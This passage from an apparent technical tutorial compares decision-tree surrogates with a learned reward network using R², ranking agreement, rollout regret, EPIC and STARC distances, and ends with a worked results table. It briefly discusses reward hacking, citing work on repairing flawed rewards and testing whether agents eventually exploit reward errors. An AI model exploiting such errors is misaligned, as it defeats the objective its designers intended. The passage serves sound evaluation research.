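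R² shortfalls can't be added this way. Suppose the target's rewards have a variance of 1, the network is 0.316 too high everywhere, and the tree is another 0.316 above the network. R² is then 0.9 both between the tree and the network and between the network and the target. Adding the two shortfalls of 0.1 would suggest an R² of 0.8 between the tree and the target, but the tree is 0.632 too high, so its MSE is 0.4 and its R² is 0.6. Squared errors can't be added, and the two R² values also divide by different variances, the network's and the target's. The square root of the MSE does obey the triangle inequality, but it still counts harmless differences in shaping and scale as error.

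Ranking disagreement rates can also be combined to bound how often a tree disagrees with people. If the tree reverses 5% of a network's rankings and the network reverses 20% of people's rankings, the tree reverses between 15% and 25% of people's rankings, provided both rates are measured on the same pairs and there are no ties.

### Training agents on both rewards

The final check, which Gleave and colleagues call the *rollout method*, looks at behaviour. One trains an agent on the network and another on the surrogate, then scores both agents under both rewards. As in Skalse and colleagues' experiments, regret in each direction is a share of the available range:

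(return of the reward's own agent − return of the other agent) / (best return − worst return)

Measuring regret in both directions can reveal differences between trees that regret under the network alone does not show. Agents trained on Tree 2 and Tree 3 both lose the whole range under N. In the other direction, N's agent loses the whole range under Tree 2 but only half under Tree 3, because going to C ranks second under Tree 3.

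As with learned rewards, the check can produce a false positive if the agent never needs the part of the surrogate that is wrong, and a false negative if training goes badly. Repeating the test with different starting states, or with the agent's usual route blocked, makes false positives less likely. The four returns help identify false negatives. If the agent trained on the surrogate scores worse under the surrogate than the agent trained on the network does, the training failed and the result isn't evidence against the surrogate.

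One agent per reward isn't enough to compare rewards reliably. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models on two reward objectives, with three seeds each, and measured an effect called behavioural dependence. The results were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under one objective, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the other. The runs differed more than the objectives did, so a comparison based on one run each could have favoured either objective.

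The agents should also start from scratch. McKinney and colleagues trained reward networks for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze each one and trained five new agents on it. Giving the original agent more training between rounds of feedback raised its own returns but lowered those of the new agents. The researchers suspect that almost all the feedback was then about good running, so the network learned little about how an untrained agent should improve. Testing a surrogate only with the original agent would not show how it scores a new agent's early, clumsy movements.

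Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected flawed rewards, then trained new agents on them with new seeds and for longer than before. The corrected rewards mostly remained effective, but the paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. A reasonable test of a surrogate uses the number of steps planned for the real system, plus a longer run to see whether the agent eventually finds an error to exploit.

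### A filled-in report for the three trees

This is how the report might begin for the three-state example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To show which policies the network N makes optimal, whatever the dynamics |
| Harmless changes | Positive scale, constant shift and shaping; episodes never end |
| Versions scored | The trees as printed, with hard splits |
| Transitions | All nine moves, equally weighted |
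| Intervals and error floor | Not needed, because every score is exact |
| Distance between seeds | Missing, because N is hand-written; a real report needs at least one more network |
| Agents | Optimal policies, calculated exactly |

The scores follow, with those of the linear formula and a constant equal to N's average for comparison. The alarm sounds when the reward falls below −5.

| Score | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Linear | Constant |
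|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.04 | 0.995 | −0.07 | 0.9996 | 0 |
| Moves with the same alarm status as N | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Pairs in N's order, different end states allowed | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | all tied |
| Pairs in N's order, same start and end | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | all tied |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.26 | undefined |
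| EPIC distance if one move in 1,000 enters A | 0 | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.03 | undefined |
| STARC distance, L₂ norms | 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 1, by convention |
| Regret under N, share of range | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Regret of N's policy under the surrogate | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Tree 1 is the right choice for the stated purpose. R² and ranking agreement over mixed end states would both have favoured Tree 2. Matching the start and end states corrects that mistake, but two pairs are not enough to distinguish Tree 1 from the linear formula.

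Tree 1 is equivalent to N under both EPIC and STARC, but these measures alone would mislead an engineer who wanted to predict the alarm. Tree 3 would also look nearly faithful under EPIC if there were few moves into A. Regret under N can't distinguish Tree 2 from Tree 3, or Tree 1 from the linear formula, even though the formula favors B over A and N does not.

The linear formula does at least as well as Tree 2 on every row, so there is no reason to use Tree 2, even for the alarm. An engineer who needs both the policy and the alarm can publish Tree 1 together with the potential it leaves out.
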